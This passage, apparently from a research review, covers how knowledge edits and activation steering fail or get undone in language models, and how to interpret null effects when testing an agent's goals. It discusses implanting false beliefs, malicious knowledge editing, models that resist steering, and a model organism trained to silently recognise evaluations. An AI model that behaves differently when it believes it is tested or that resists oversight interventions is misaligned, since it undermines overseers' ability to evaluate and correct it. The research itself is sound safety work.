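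At the prompt's last token, replacements in the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. The researchers traced this to attention heads whose outputs promote the old answer, such as heads 27.20, 31.6 and 31.7 in LLaMA3. They then set the outputs of the most prominent heads to zero while the model processed the added text and the prompt. After ROME edits, the average probabilities of the two answers changed as follows:

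| Model | Old answer | Old answer, heads removed | New answer | New answer, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 57% | 36% | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 37% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 40% | 14% | 21% |

The new answer became stronger and the old one weaker, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to cause. But the old answer stayed ahead in all three models. Other components may also carry it, or they may have compensated for the missing heads, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

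A narrower intervention had a similar but smaller effect. Each head writes a weighted sum of fixed directions, and the researchers deleted only the 10 percent of directions in these heads that contributed most to the old answer. In LLaMA3, this lowered the old answer's probability from 61 to 49 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 23 percent.

The added text contains the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt, much as the name movers copy "Mary", rather than retrieving a stored fact. Adding text about a third person would test this. If the edited model then output that person's name, copying would be enough to explain the result.

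A second experiment by Xie and colleagues is some evidence against copying. They trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to stop answering questions about chosen subjects, then searched for strings of tokens that made it answer again, which need not contain the answer themselves. Late heads again promoted the old answer, and deleting their most important directions lowered that answer's probability from 54 to 29 percent. But the experiment covered only 50 prompts, and the training changed the model differently than ROME does.

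### Where a fact appears to be, and where an edit works

If a model stores each fact in a particular layer, editing that layer should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) already recalled correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much information different MLP layers carried, and ROME to edit the fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

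Tracing results hardly predicted how well edits worked. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

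The 94.7 percent figure probably reflects little more than a drop at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every other layer tested. That left almost no variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most about 3 percentage points.

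Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with edits to activations. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and made its answers more truthful by editing them. With their method, editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of them worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part normally holds the information.

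### A second copy or a stronger signal?

Redundancy is one explanation for these results. Causal tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, so an edit could leave the original fact in place and only add a competing answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." McGrath and colleagues' results on factual prompts also suggest that several layers can support the same answer. However, tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, and these needn't be in the same layers as the weights that store it.

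An edit can also succeed when there is no second copy of the old fact, because a strong enough vector from almost any layer can outweigh everything else in the residual stream. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME writes such a vector. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed toward the new answer about 35 times as hard as it normally pushes toward a true one, and later attention layers amplified the effect. The edited model gave new answers an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the old answers in the original model. *STEAM* (2025) likewise reports that the probability of an edited answer jumps in the middle layers, while the probability of an ordinary fact rises gradually.

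Holmov and colleagues then tested whether the old facts survive. They used 3,000 edits to train a mask that deletes about 10 percent of the weights in the edited layer, and applied it to models with other edits. Without the mask, GPT-2 XL preferred the old answer after 0.2 percent of ROME edits. With the mask, it did so after 82 percent of edits to facts the mask had not been trained on. The mask could not have learned these facts, so the old information must still have been in the model.

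They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact instead of overwriting it. The old answer could return without a copy in another layer, though, because ROME adds its change to the old matrix. Deleting the entries that hold most of the change could bring back much of that same layer's original output.

The same arithmetic may partly explain superficial editing. Earlier text changes the key at the subject's last token. If the changed key gives s = 0.6, the layer makes only 60 percent of the correction toward "Paris" and keeps more of its old output. ROME averages the key over random texts to reduce this effect, but those texts are only 2 to 10 tokens long, while the Wikipedia summaries run up to three sentences. A partial correction would fit the weaker new answer that Xie and colleagues saw in the early layers.

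There is good evidence that old facts often survive an edit, but much less evidence that they survive as separate copies. To check for a copy elsewhere, researchers could delete the edited layer's output at the subject's last token, using a prompt that doesn't mention the old answer. If the model still answered "Seattle", another part of it must be supplying that answer.

### Concepts that return through training

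Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied recovery of another kind. They fine-tuned three small models to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently these responded to place names and other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model again. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

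| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | 2 epochs of training | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability, then regained most of it within two epochs (passes through the training data) of retraining. The last layer originally held the largest share of the neurons that respond most to place names, but after retraining, layer 4 did. Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to something related before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

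The results for DistilGPT2 are less convincing. Removing random neurons hurt its performance more than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking probably missed many of the neurons the model relied on. The measure of where the concept went also only ranks neurons against each other, so some will always count as the most responsive, even if none responds strongly.

This recovery is a different process from self-repair. DistilBERT scored 0.034 right after the removal, when later layers could already compensate, so any self-repair had restored almost no performance. The model recovered only after gradient descent changed its remaining weights, using almost 15,000 sentences in which people had marked the place names, so the labels supplied the concept again. The damaged network may have kept traces of the concept that made relearning faster, but the recovery doesn't prove this.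 Relearning also can't explain a null effect that researchers measure before any further training.

Training can also weaken an edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive later fine-tuning less well than facts from the original training. It hypothesizes that an edit sits mostly in the layer that researchers changed, while original knowledge is spread over many layers.

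### Whether new facts hold up in reasoning

To test an agent's goals by changing a fact, a researcher needs the agent to use the new fact in tasks that never mention it. Locate-and-edit methods often fail to produce this behavior. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success on the edited facts but much lower accuracy on questions that combine several facts.

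One reason the old answer returns is the depth of the edit. To say which country the Space Needle is in, a model may first recall the city and then look up its country. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* that ROME edits in later layers can supply the new city too late for this second step, much like the Othello edits made after the model had worked out its moves. Making the edit redundantly raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but somewhat reduced fluency and accuracy on unrelated facts.

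A wrong answer after an edit may come from damage to the model rather than the return of the old fact. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that editing a model's weights consistently damages its general abilities. Giving the model the updated fact as retrieved text worked better in every condition they tested. *CRANE* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, some editing methods almost completely destroy the ability to write out reasoning in the required format. Standard tests miss this because they don't evaluate the reasoning.

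*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to give Llama 3.3 70B a false belief: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 AI-written documents that treat the claim as true. The 24 false claims included one that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included direct questions about each claim and tasks that depended on it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.

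AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often changed one consequence of a claim without making the others fit, though the researchers had to break each detailed story into single sentences to use it. Prompted models applied the claims in related tasks but often gave them up when another model argued against them. Models trained on documents mostly kept the beliefs, even when the researchers told them their training had included something false.

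Longer reasoning didn't bring the old facts back either. Slocum and colleagues trained six false claims into Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. In the cake example, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. The trained models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning, although models can recover partway through a text, as the next section describes.

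The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A researcher who tested it only on physics problems would have concluded that the new law had fully replaced the old one.

Training on documents also seems to instill beliefs more firmly than teaching a model to accept claims in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models to treat whatever appeared under a special tag as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenges the models gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs trained in one at a time.

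Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the activations produced by ordinary true and false statements. These probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test with a smaller Llama model, they trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents may leave other traces, such as more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text contains.

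## A language model that corrects itself while being steered

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents rarely reversed a conclusion partway through an answer. But Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in that study, sometimes reverses course when researchers push its activations toward an irrelevant topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked it how to calculate probability while adding a vector associated with human body positions to its activations. It began with an answer about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, although the researchers were still adding the vector. They call this self-correction endogenous steering resistance.

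### How the experiment works

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it writes. McKenzie and colleagues took their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a label such as "Hawaiian tourism itinerary descriptions". To push the model toward a latent, the team multiplied its direction by a chosen strength and added the result to the residual stream at layer 33 of 80, at every token the model generated.

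The 38 questions were about everyday tasks, such as adding fractions or folding a fitted sheet. For each question, the researchers excluded latents that are active in a normal answer. They also excluded abstract latents, because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. Weak steering has little effect and very strong steering produces gibberish, so they set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100. Unsteered answers averaged about 91.

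Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the responses. It split a response into attempts only where the text explicitly started over, and graded each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. A response counts as a recovery if the last attempt scores higher than the first. In the probability example, the first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second lost points partly because it mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

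### How often the model recovers

Of 4,877 steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4 percent contained more than one attempt and 3.8 percent ended in a recovery, so about half of the restarts helped. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2 percent of responses and recovered in under 1 percent. None of the 7,892 responses generated without steering contained a restart.

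The effect doesn't seem to depend on the judge or on the sparse autoencoder. Llama-3.3-70B also had the most recoveries when four other models judged the responses. When the researchers steered it with vectors taken from its activations on random Wikipedia articles, it recovered in 3.6 percent of 278 responses.

The exact recovery rate means less because it depends on tuning the steering strength for each latent. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for all latents, the best rate was 1.0 percent. They also chose layer 33 partly because recoveries were easier to interpret there. But the count misses responses that drift back to the question without announcing it. They tried a judge that looked for these gradual returns, but dropped it because it flagged far more of them than a human rater did. With only five models from two families, they can't tell whether size, architecture or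 training explains why the largest model recovers most.

### Is the text enough to trigger a restart?

The model might restart because something in it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because the text it has written so far is off topic. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and had the model continue them without steering.

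With steering off, the model restarted after off-topic text in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95 percent of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, it restarted on the same questions in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without ongoing steering, and steering may even hinder self-correction.

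### Staying on topic under the push

After the model has written a correction, it still has to finish the answer while the researchers push it off topic. The corrected text may help, because a language model tends to continue in the vein of what it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues measured this with 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score that can't be compared with the earlier ones:

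| Steered text being scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Written with no text before it | 8.7 |
| Written after on-topic text from an unsteered run, matched in length to the correction | 30.4 |
| Written by the model after correcting itself | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points and the natural correction raised it by about 46, so the researchers conclude that such text explains roughly half of the improvement. For the rest, they suggest that the model's corrective wording may be better context than a generic on-topic passage, that self-correction may engage other internal mechanisms, or that the model may use the steering itself as information about what to suppress.

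However, the comparison favors the last row, because its 447 responses were included only if their corrections worked, while the other two rows include both good and bad continuations. This selection may explain some of the remaining 24 points. A fairer test would cut every restarted response just after the corrective phrase, including those where the restart failed, and generate new continuations from there. Until someone does this, the evidence for sustained resistance beyond the effect of the text is weak.

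### Removing latents linked to self-correction

The researchers also looked for parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They compared the model's activations when a question was followed by its own answer and when it was followed by an answer to a different question, and picked 26 latents that differed between the two cases. Setting these latents to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while the quality of first attempts hardly changed. The recovery rate was 4.2 percent when they instead removed random latents with similar activity, so the effect is specific to the chosen set.

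The first version of the paper, from February 2026, called this evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, repeats the phrase in its announcement *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*. The revised paper is rightly more careful. About half of the 26 latents are no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, removing only the latents that are more active on mismatched answers lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.3 percent, and removing only the others lowered it to 2.9 percent. Removing all 26 lowered it only to 3.8 percent, though each of these figures is based on 12 or fewer recoveries.

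About three-quarters of recoveries remain after the ablation, so other latents may contribute too, or later layers may compensate.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to break off and return to the question whenever it drifted off topic. This raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and the recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. About half of the restarts helped, with or without the instruction.

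Fine-tuning had a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote training examples in which an assistant goes off topic, admits the mistake and then answers the question. The researchers trained Llama only on the text from the admission onward, so that it would not learn to go off topic. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. It may have learned the phrases of self-correction without the ability to recover, or the continued steering may limit how good any second attempt can be. Training the model while steering it might have produced a different result, but the researchers did not try this.

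### Repair through generated text

In Othello-GPT, later layers could recompute a disc's color before the model predicted a move. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that something similar happens during steering, with successive layers pulling a disturbed activation back toward its normal values. If the repair succeeds, the edit doesn't affect the output.

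Llama recovers differently, because the edit has to affect its output before the model can correct itself. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text changes while the weights and the push stay the same. The push enters at layer 33, so the earlier layers process both the question and the off-topic answer without any edit. They can detect the mismatch between the two, and the model's next words can respond to it.

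An edit could also affect later tokens directly, not just through the text, because the model attends to the edited activations of earlier tokens. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested this in the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, with a vector added at paragraph breaks, by running the same finished text through the model with and without the edits and comparing the probability of each token. The probabilities of tokens right after an edited break changed a great deal. For all other tokens, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. In this experiment, past edits therefore influenced later tokens almost entirely through the words they had produced.

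### Evidence from other models

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, also recover from changes to their own text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata changed correct chains from nine models, for instance by inserting a false mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated problem. The models usually still reached the right answer, but they often wrote much more to get there. Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" became more common right after the change and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

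Expressing doubt seems to contribute to the model's recovery. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in the reasoning raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points. Rewriting a chain of reasoning in a more assertive style, without changing its content, reduced both doubt and accuracy.

von Recum and colleagues also let one model continue another's altered chain. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered from changes to its own chains 65 percent of the time, but when the 32-billion-parameter QwQ took over those chains, the figure was 97 percent. QwQ had no access to the smaller model's activations, so the text and its own processing were enough for the recovery. This supports the text-based explanation for Llama's restarts, though nobody was steering these models while they recovered.

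Other experiments show that steering can last. In an earlier test on the same small Qwen model, Vitenko steered against doubt. Without steering, 16 to 47 percent of paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt, depending on their position. With steering, at most 0.5 percent did, even as far as the 50th paragraph. The edit may last partly because it suppresses phrases that often precede a recovery. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), one method kept Qwen3-8B on the steered concept over 20 turns of conversation, and the share of replies that expressed it rose from 95 to 98 percent. Several older methods did badly in the same test, one because the model began repeating itself.

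McKenzie and colleagues worry that resistance could interfere with steering meant to make models safer. So far it doesn't seem to be a general obstacle, because *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering restored honest answers in Llama-3.3-70B when it had been maliciously prompted to be dishonest.

A model can report that it is being steered without resisting the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to say when someone had added a vector to their activations, and the best one detected 95.5 percent of additions. They then steered five of the trained models toward wrong answers to factual questions. The steering succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than it did in the original models. One reason is that the original models became incoherent when steered strongly,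 while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that larger models are harder to steer into stating false facts. The author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author suspects that they recall facts through more redundant circuits, which would be a repair within the forward pass. The test covered only a few questions, and commenters objected that it used a very simple form of steering.

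### More chances in a long run

An edit probably has more chances to be undone when an agent works for many steps, because each step adds input that the edit doesn't cover, including the agent's own notes, the results of its actions and new observations. This is an inference, since none of these experiments edited an agent's representation of its surroundings and then followed the agent through a long task.

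As a rough illustration, suppose each response had a 3.8 percent chance of recovery, independent of the others. At least one recovery would occur in 54 percent of runs with 20 responses and 86 percent of runs with 50. Real responses aren't independent, and a single recovery needn't last. Text can also reinforce an edit. The document-trained models of Slocum and colleagues often defended their false beliefs with details from the invented story when another model argued against those beliefs over four turns.

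Whether the model corrects itself depends largely on whether anything in the input contradicts the edit. An answer about body positions clearly doesn't fit a question about probability, but a wrong location for a coin may seem plausible until the agent gets there. Suppose a researcher changes the agent's representation of the coin's location from east to west, and the agent walks west, finds an empty room, writes that the coin must be elsewhere and turns back east. If the researcher records only where the agent ends up, the edit will seem to have had no effect, even though it determined the agent's first steps.

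## What a null effect says about an agent's goals

If an edited agent walks west, finds an empty room and turns back, the edit at least did something. Often, though, the agent keeps walking east. This null effect could mean that the agent lacks the proposed goal or that the edit didn't reach its decision-making. It is therefore evidence against the goal only to the extent that the researcher has reason to believe the edit reached the decision-making.

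### How far a null effect should lower belief

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks the agent is equally likely to pursue the coin or not. If the agent does pursue it and the edit reaches the decision, the agent changes course with probability 0.9. Otherwise the probability is 0.05 rather than zero, because an edit can disturb an agent for unrelated reasons.

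Now suppose the edit fails to reach the decision 60 percent of the time. For an agent that pursues the coin,

P(no change) = 1 − (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.61

For an agent that doesn't, the probability of no change is 0.95. Since the researcher started at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(pursues the coin, given no change) = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39

| How often the edit fails | Belief in the goal after no change | Belief in the goal after a change |
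|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.94 |

If the agent changes course after either edit, that is strong evidence that it pursues the coin, because an agent without that goal rarely turns. A null effect is strong evidence against the goal only if the edit is reliable.

Repeating the experiment on the same agent provides less evidence than independent trials would, because the weights are the same in every run and a backup that cancels the edit once will probably cancel it again. Suppose the researcher applies the unreliable edit ten times and the agent never turns. If the edit had an independent 60 percent chance of failing in each run, belief in the goal would drop to about 0.01. If the edit either always fails or never does, belief is 0.375 after the first null effect, and further runs can't lower it.

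Arghal and colleagues overwrote their grid agent's activations one layer at a time, and its chosen action didn't change in any of 456 runs. Those runs covered three layers, four sets of token positions and two directions of replacement, or about two dozen different edits. They are therefore much weaker evidence than 456 different edits would be.

Researchers can estimate some of these probabilities by moving the real coin to see how often the agent turns in response, and by adding random vectors to see how often it turns without a reason. In the Sokoban agent, random vectors produced the target behavior about 30 percent of the time in five of six tests, so 0.05 may be too low.

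The failure rate is harder to estimate. One way is to apply the same edit to a similar agent that is known to pursue the coin. If that agent turns in 39 percent of runs, the edit takes effect in (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 40 percent of them. But the two agents may differ, and McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If the same is true of edited representations, edits will fail most often in the agents that rely most on the coin's location.

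### Preemption and overdetermination

David Hume wrote in 1748 that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. In 1973 David Lewis made this idea precise by saying that an event E depends on C if E would happen with C but not without it. This test misses causes that can be removed without changing the effect, and philosophers have long studied such cases. An ablation applies the test to one part of a network, and Mueller argues that interpretability researchers rely on it without allowing for its known failures.

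The story of Suzy and Billy contains both of the failures that matter here. Philosophers call it preemption when Suzy's rock arrives first, as with a backup head, and overdetermination when both rocks hit at once, as with two copies that both drive the output. (The two-copy example from BERT is neither, because the model used only one copy and the edit changed the other.)

*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) presents a small programming language for puzzles about causation. It draws one puzzle as a diagram of neurons in which a general's neuron makes a private's neuron fire. A major's neuron is a backup, so the private's neuron still fires if the general's is silenced. The paper also points out that two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs but differ in what causes what. Behavior alone therefore can't always reveal the cause.

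Joseph Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016), which McGrath and colleagues suggest as a guide to the hydra effect, improves on the simple test by holding some other facts fixed. In one version of his definition, Suzy's throw is a cause if the bottle would survive without it, with certain other variables held at their actual values. Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

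For a network, this means making the edit while holding the backup at its output from the intact run, as Gong and colleagues did when they froze heads in GPT-2 small. Freezing doesn't help with overdetermination, because Billy's rock actually hit the bottle, and the bottle still breaks when that hit is held fixed. Halpern's definition then treats the two throws together as the cause, so in a network the researcher has to change both copies at once.

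The answer also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Without a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, the researcher can't tell preemption from overdetermination. Similarly, a researcher who treats a whole layer as one unit can't freeze a single backup head inside it.

Mueller also points out that demonstrating each link in a causal chain separately doesn't show that the whole chain holds, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In the same way, an edit can change what a later layer does, and that layer can determine the agent's next step, without the edit changing the step.

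Halpern gives sufficient conditions for causal links to be transitive, meaning that if one variable affects a second and the second affects a third, the first also affects the third. Changing the first variable must be able to put the second into any of its possible states, and every path from the first to the third must pass through the second. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, while the entire residual stream might. A complete cut in Othello-GPT has the same path requirement.

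### Checking whether the edit reached the decision

Several checks can make a null effect more informative. Each rules out a different explanation, and the later ones interfere more with the network.

#### Move the real coin

The simplest check is to move the coin itself west, without editing the network. If the agent follows it, its behavior depends on where the coin is. A null effect from the edit then suggests a problem with the edit and is only weak evidence against the coin being the agent's goal. If the agent still walks east, that is already evidence against that goal, unless the agent can't see the coin or can't find a way to it.

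When researchers can move the coin itself, a null effect from editing the agent's internal representation of it adds little evidence about the agent's goals. Internal edits are more useful for states that are hard to change through the input, such as a model's belief that someone is testing it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model for studying that belief. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried to change the belief with a sentence in the prompt, and separately with a vector that they added at six layers. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the symbol:

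| Questions | No change | Prompt: not an evaluation | Prompt: deployment | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 97.9 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real users' requests) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

The vector had little effect on MMLU, but telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation removed the symbol almost completely. So the model doesn't write the symbol out of habit when it gets an exam question, as the vector result alone might suggest. Telling the model this may work partly as an instruction, though, and not only by changing what the model believes.

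The choice of control also matters. Telling the model that it was in deployment hardly changed its answers to exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues note that someone can evaluate a model in deployment, so the statement doesn't contradict the model's belief that it is being evaluated. A researcher who used only this prompt would have found a null effect even in the control. Yet this prompt is the closer match for a vector that points toward deployment, and the vector did better than the prompt on all four sets of questions. The vector's weak effect on MMLU may therefore come from a poor choice of direction rather than from repair.

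The vector worked much better on WildChat, perhaps because the model's belief was weaker there and a small change was enough to reverse it. So an edit's success rate on one kind of input may not apply to another. The control failed on two sets of agentic tasks, where the symbol appeared in only 0.4 and 6.3 percent of answers even when the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. A null effect from steering would therefore mean very little on those tasks.

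#### Read the edited state at every later layer

Next, the researcher can probe for the coin's location at every layer after the edit, using probes that weren't used to make the edit. As in Othello-GPT, if the reading returns to "east", later layers have restored the old location. If it stays at "west", the edit may still have come too late, or the probes may have missed a copy of the old location.

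The readings need a comparison with an unedited run in which the coin really is in the west. Representations can also fade on their own, which a researcher could otherwise mistake for repair. In the agent that Arghal and colleagues studied, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 percent before reasoning to 60 percent afterward. They suggest that the agent's activations shift away from the layout of the grid and toward the next action.

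A direction that works well for editing a network's representations can work poorly for reading them. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiments, the vector that changed the symbol's frequency most predicted the symbol no better than chance on three of the four datasets where they tested it. (On BBH, the wording of the prompts gave the answer away.) A researcher who used that vector to check an edit made with it would have learned little.

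Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An edit that does nothing would score low because its completeness would be very low, even though its selectivity would be perfect. But completeness matters more for judging a null effect, so researchers should report it separately.

#### Change every copy, or start without a coin

The researcher can then edit every known copy of the coin's location and repeat the edit at each later layer up to the decision. Dropout probes, which Tucker and colleagues introduced, can help find copies that an ordinary probe misses. If the agent still walks east, the known copies and restoration between layers are no longer good explanations for the null effect.

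Testing the copies one at a time isn't enough. In three of the four models Ahmad and colleagues studied, a pair of neurons carried much of the signal for whether a statement was true. Changing both neurons had a larger downstream effect than changing either one, and when the changes were small, the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Changing only one left the other still carrying part of the signal.

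Mueller recommends adding a signal where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. For the coin, this means showing the agent a building with no coin and writing "west" into the network. The image then contains no old location for later layers to recover, so such recovery can't explain a failure to go west. But the network might still work out from the image that there is no coin.

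#### Freeze or remove the components that respond

If later components seem to cancel the edit, the researcher can freeze them at their outputs from the intact run. If the agent turns west only when they are frozen, their response to the edit was what kept it walking east. If it still walks east with them frozen, their response can't explain the remaining null effect.

In an agent, the researcher can't freeze everything downstream of the edit, because some of those components have to turn "west" into a step west, and freezing them would guarantee a null effect. The researcher has to freeze only the components that restore the old location, which requires knowing which ones they are. Freezing a component would also preserve "east" if that component carries a second copy of the old location.

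Co-ablation avoids that last problem by removing the suspected backups while the edit is in place. Conditional co-ablation can suggest which components to remove. The researcher should also remove the same components without making the edit, because an agent that turns west after losing ten heads may just be malfunctioning. Neither freezing nor co-ablation rules out backups that nobody has thought to test.

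#### Vary the strength

Finally, the researcher can increase the edit's strength gradually, from no change to slightly past a complete switch. If the agent's behavior stays the same over the whole range, that rules out the edit being too weak. If the agent turns only at extreme strengths, the edit may be disrupting the network instead of changing its world model.

Making an edit stronger can also increase the network's opposition to it. Ahmad and colleagues increased the edit to four times the size of a full switch between true and false. Over this range, one neuron in the Gemma model went from opposing the correct answer by 2.1 logits to supporting it by 3.9, summed over a true and a false statement. Edits this large push the network far from its normal state, so a null effect is weak evidence of how it usually works.

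### What the checks cost

Broader and stronger edits are more likely to affect the decision, but also more likely to activate hidden pathways that natural inputs never use. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models to test which edits would use them. One method tested, distributed alignment search, learns which part of the activations to swap by optimizing for the expected answer. When the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81 to 100 percent of this method's successes on a task about gender worked mainly through them.

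The usual safeguard is to check how far the edited activations lie from natural ones. Liu found that these distances were worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes on the gender task, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, and that their AUC never exceeded 0.62 on any task. Liu's own detector reached 0.82 to 1.00, but only when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. These results show that the problem can occur and is hard to spot, but not how common it is in ordinary networks, because Liu added the pathways.

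*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a way to limit the problem by moving the edited activations to a weighted average of natural activations for the intended state, such as "coin in the west". An average can still be unnatural. Mueller mentions two neurons whose joint activity always lies on a circle. The average of points around that circle is its center, where the activity never lies.

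In the earlier calculation, this kind of damage mostly weakens positive results. Suppose a broad edit fails 5 percent of the time but makes agents turn for unrelated reasons with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05. After a null effect, the probability that the agent has the goal is 0.16, slightly higher than the 0.13 for the clean edit. After a change of course, it is 0.74, well below the clean edit's 0.94. A researcher who wants to rule out a goal can therefore accept a cruder edit than one who wants to establish it.

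Freezing and co-ablation have a different drawback, which is that they change the system under study. Freezing a backup at its usual values while the rest of the network represents "west" creates a combination that may never arise on its own. The experiment shows what the edited part contributes without the self-repair that is possible in the agent people use.

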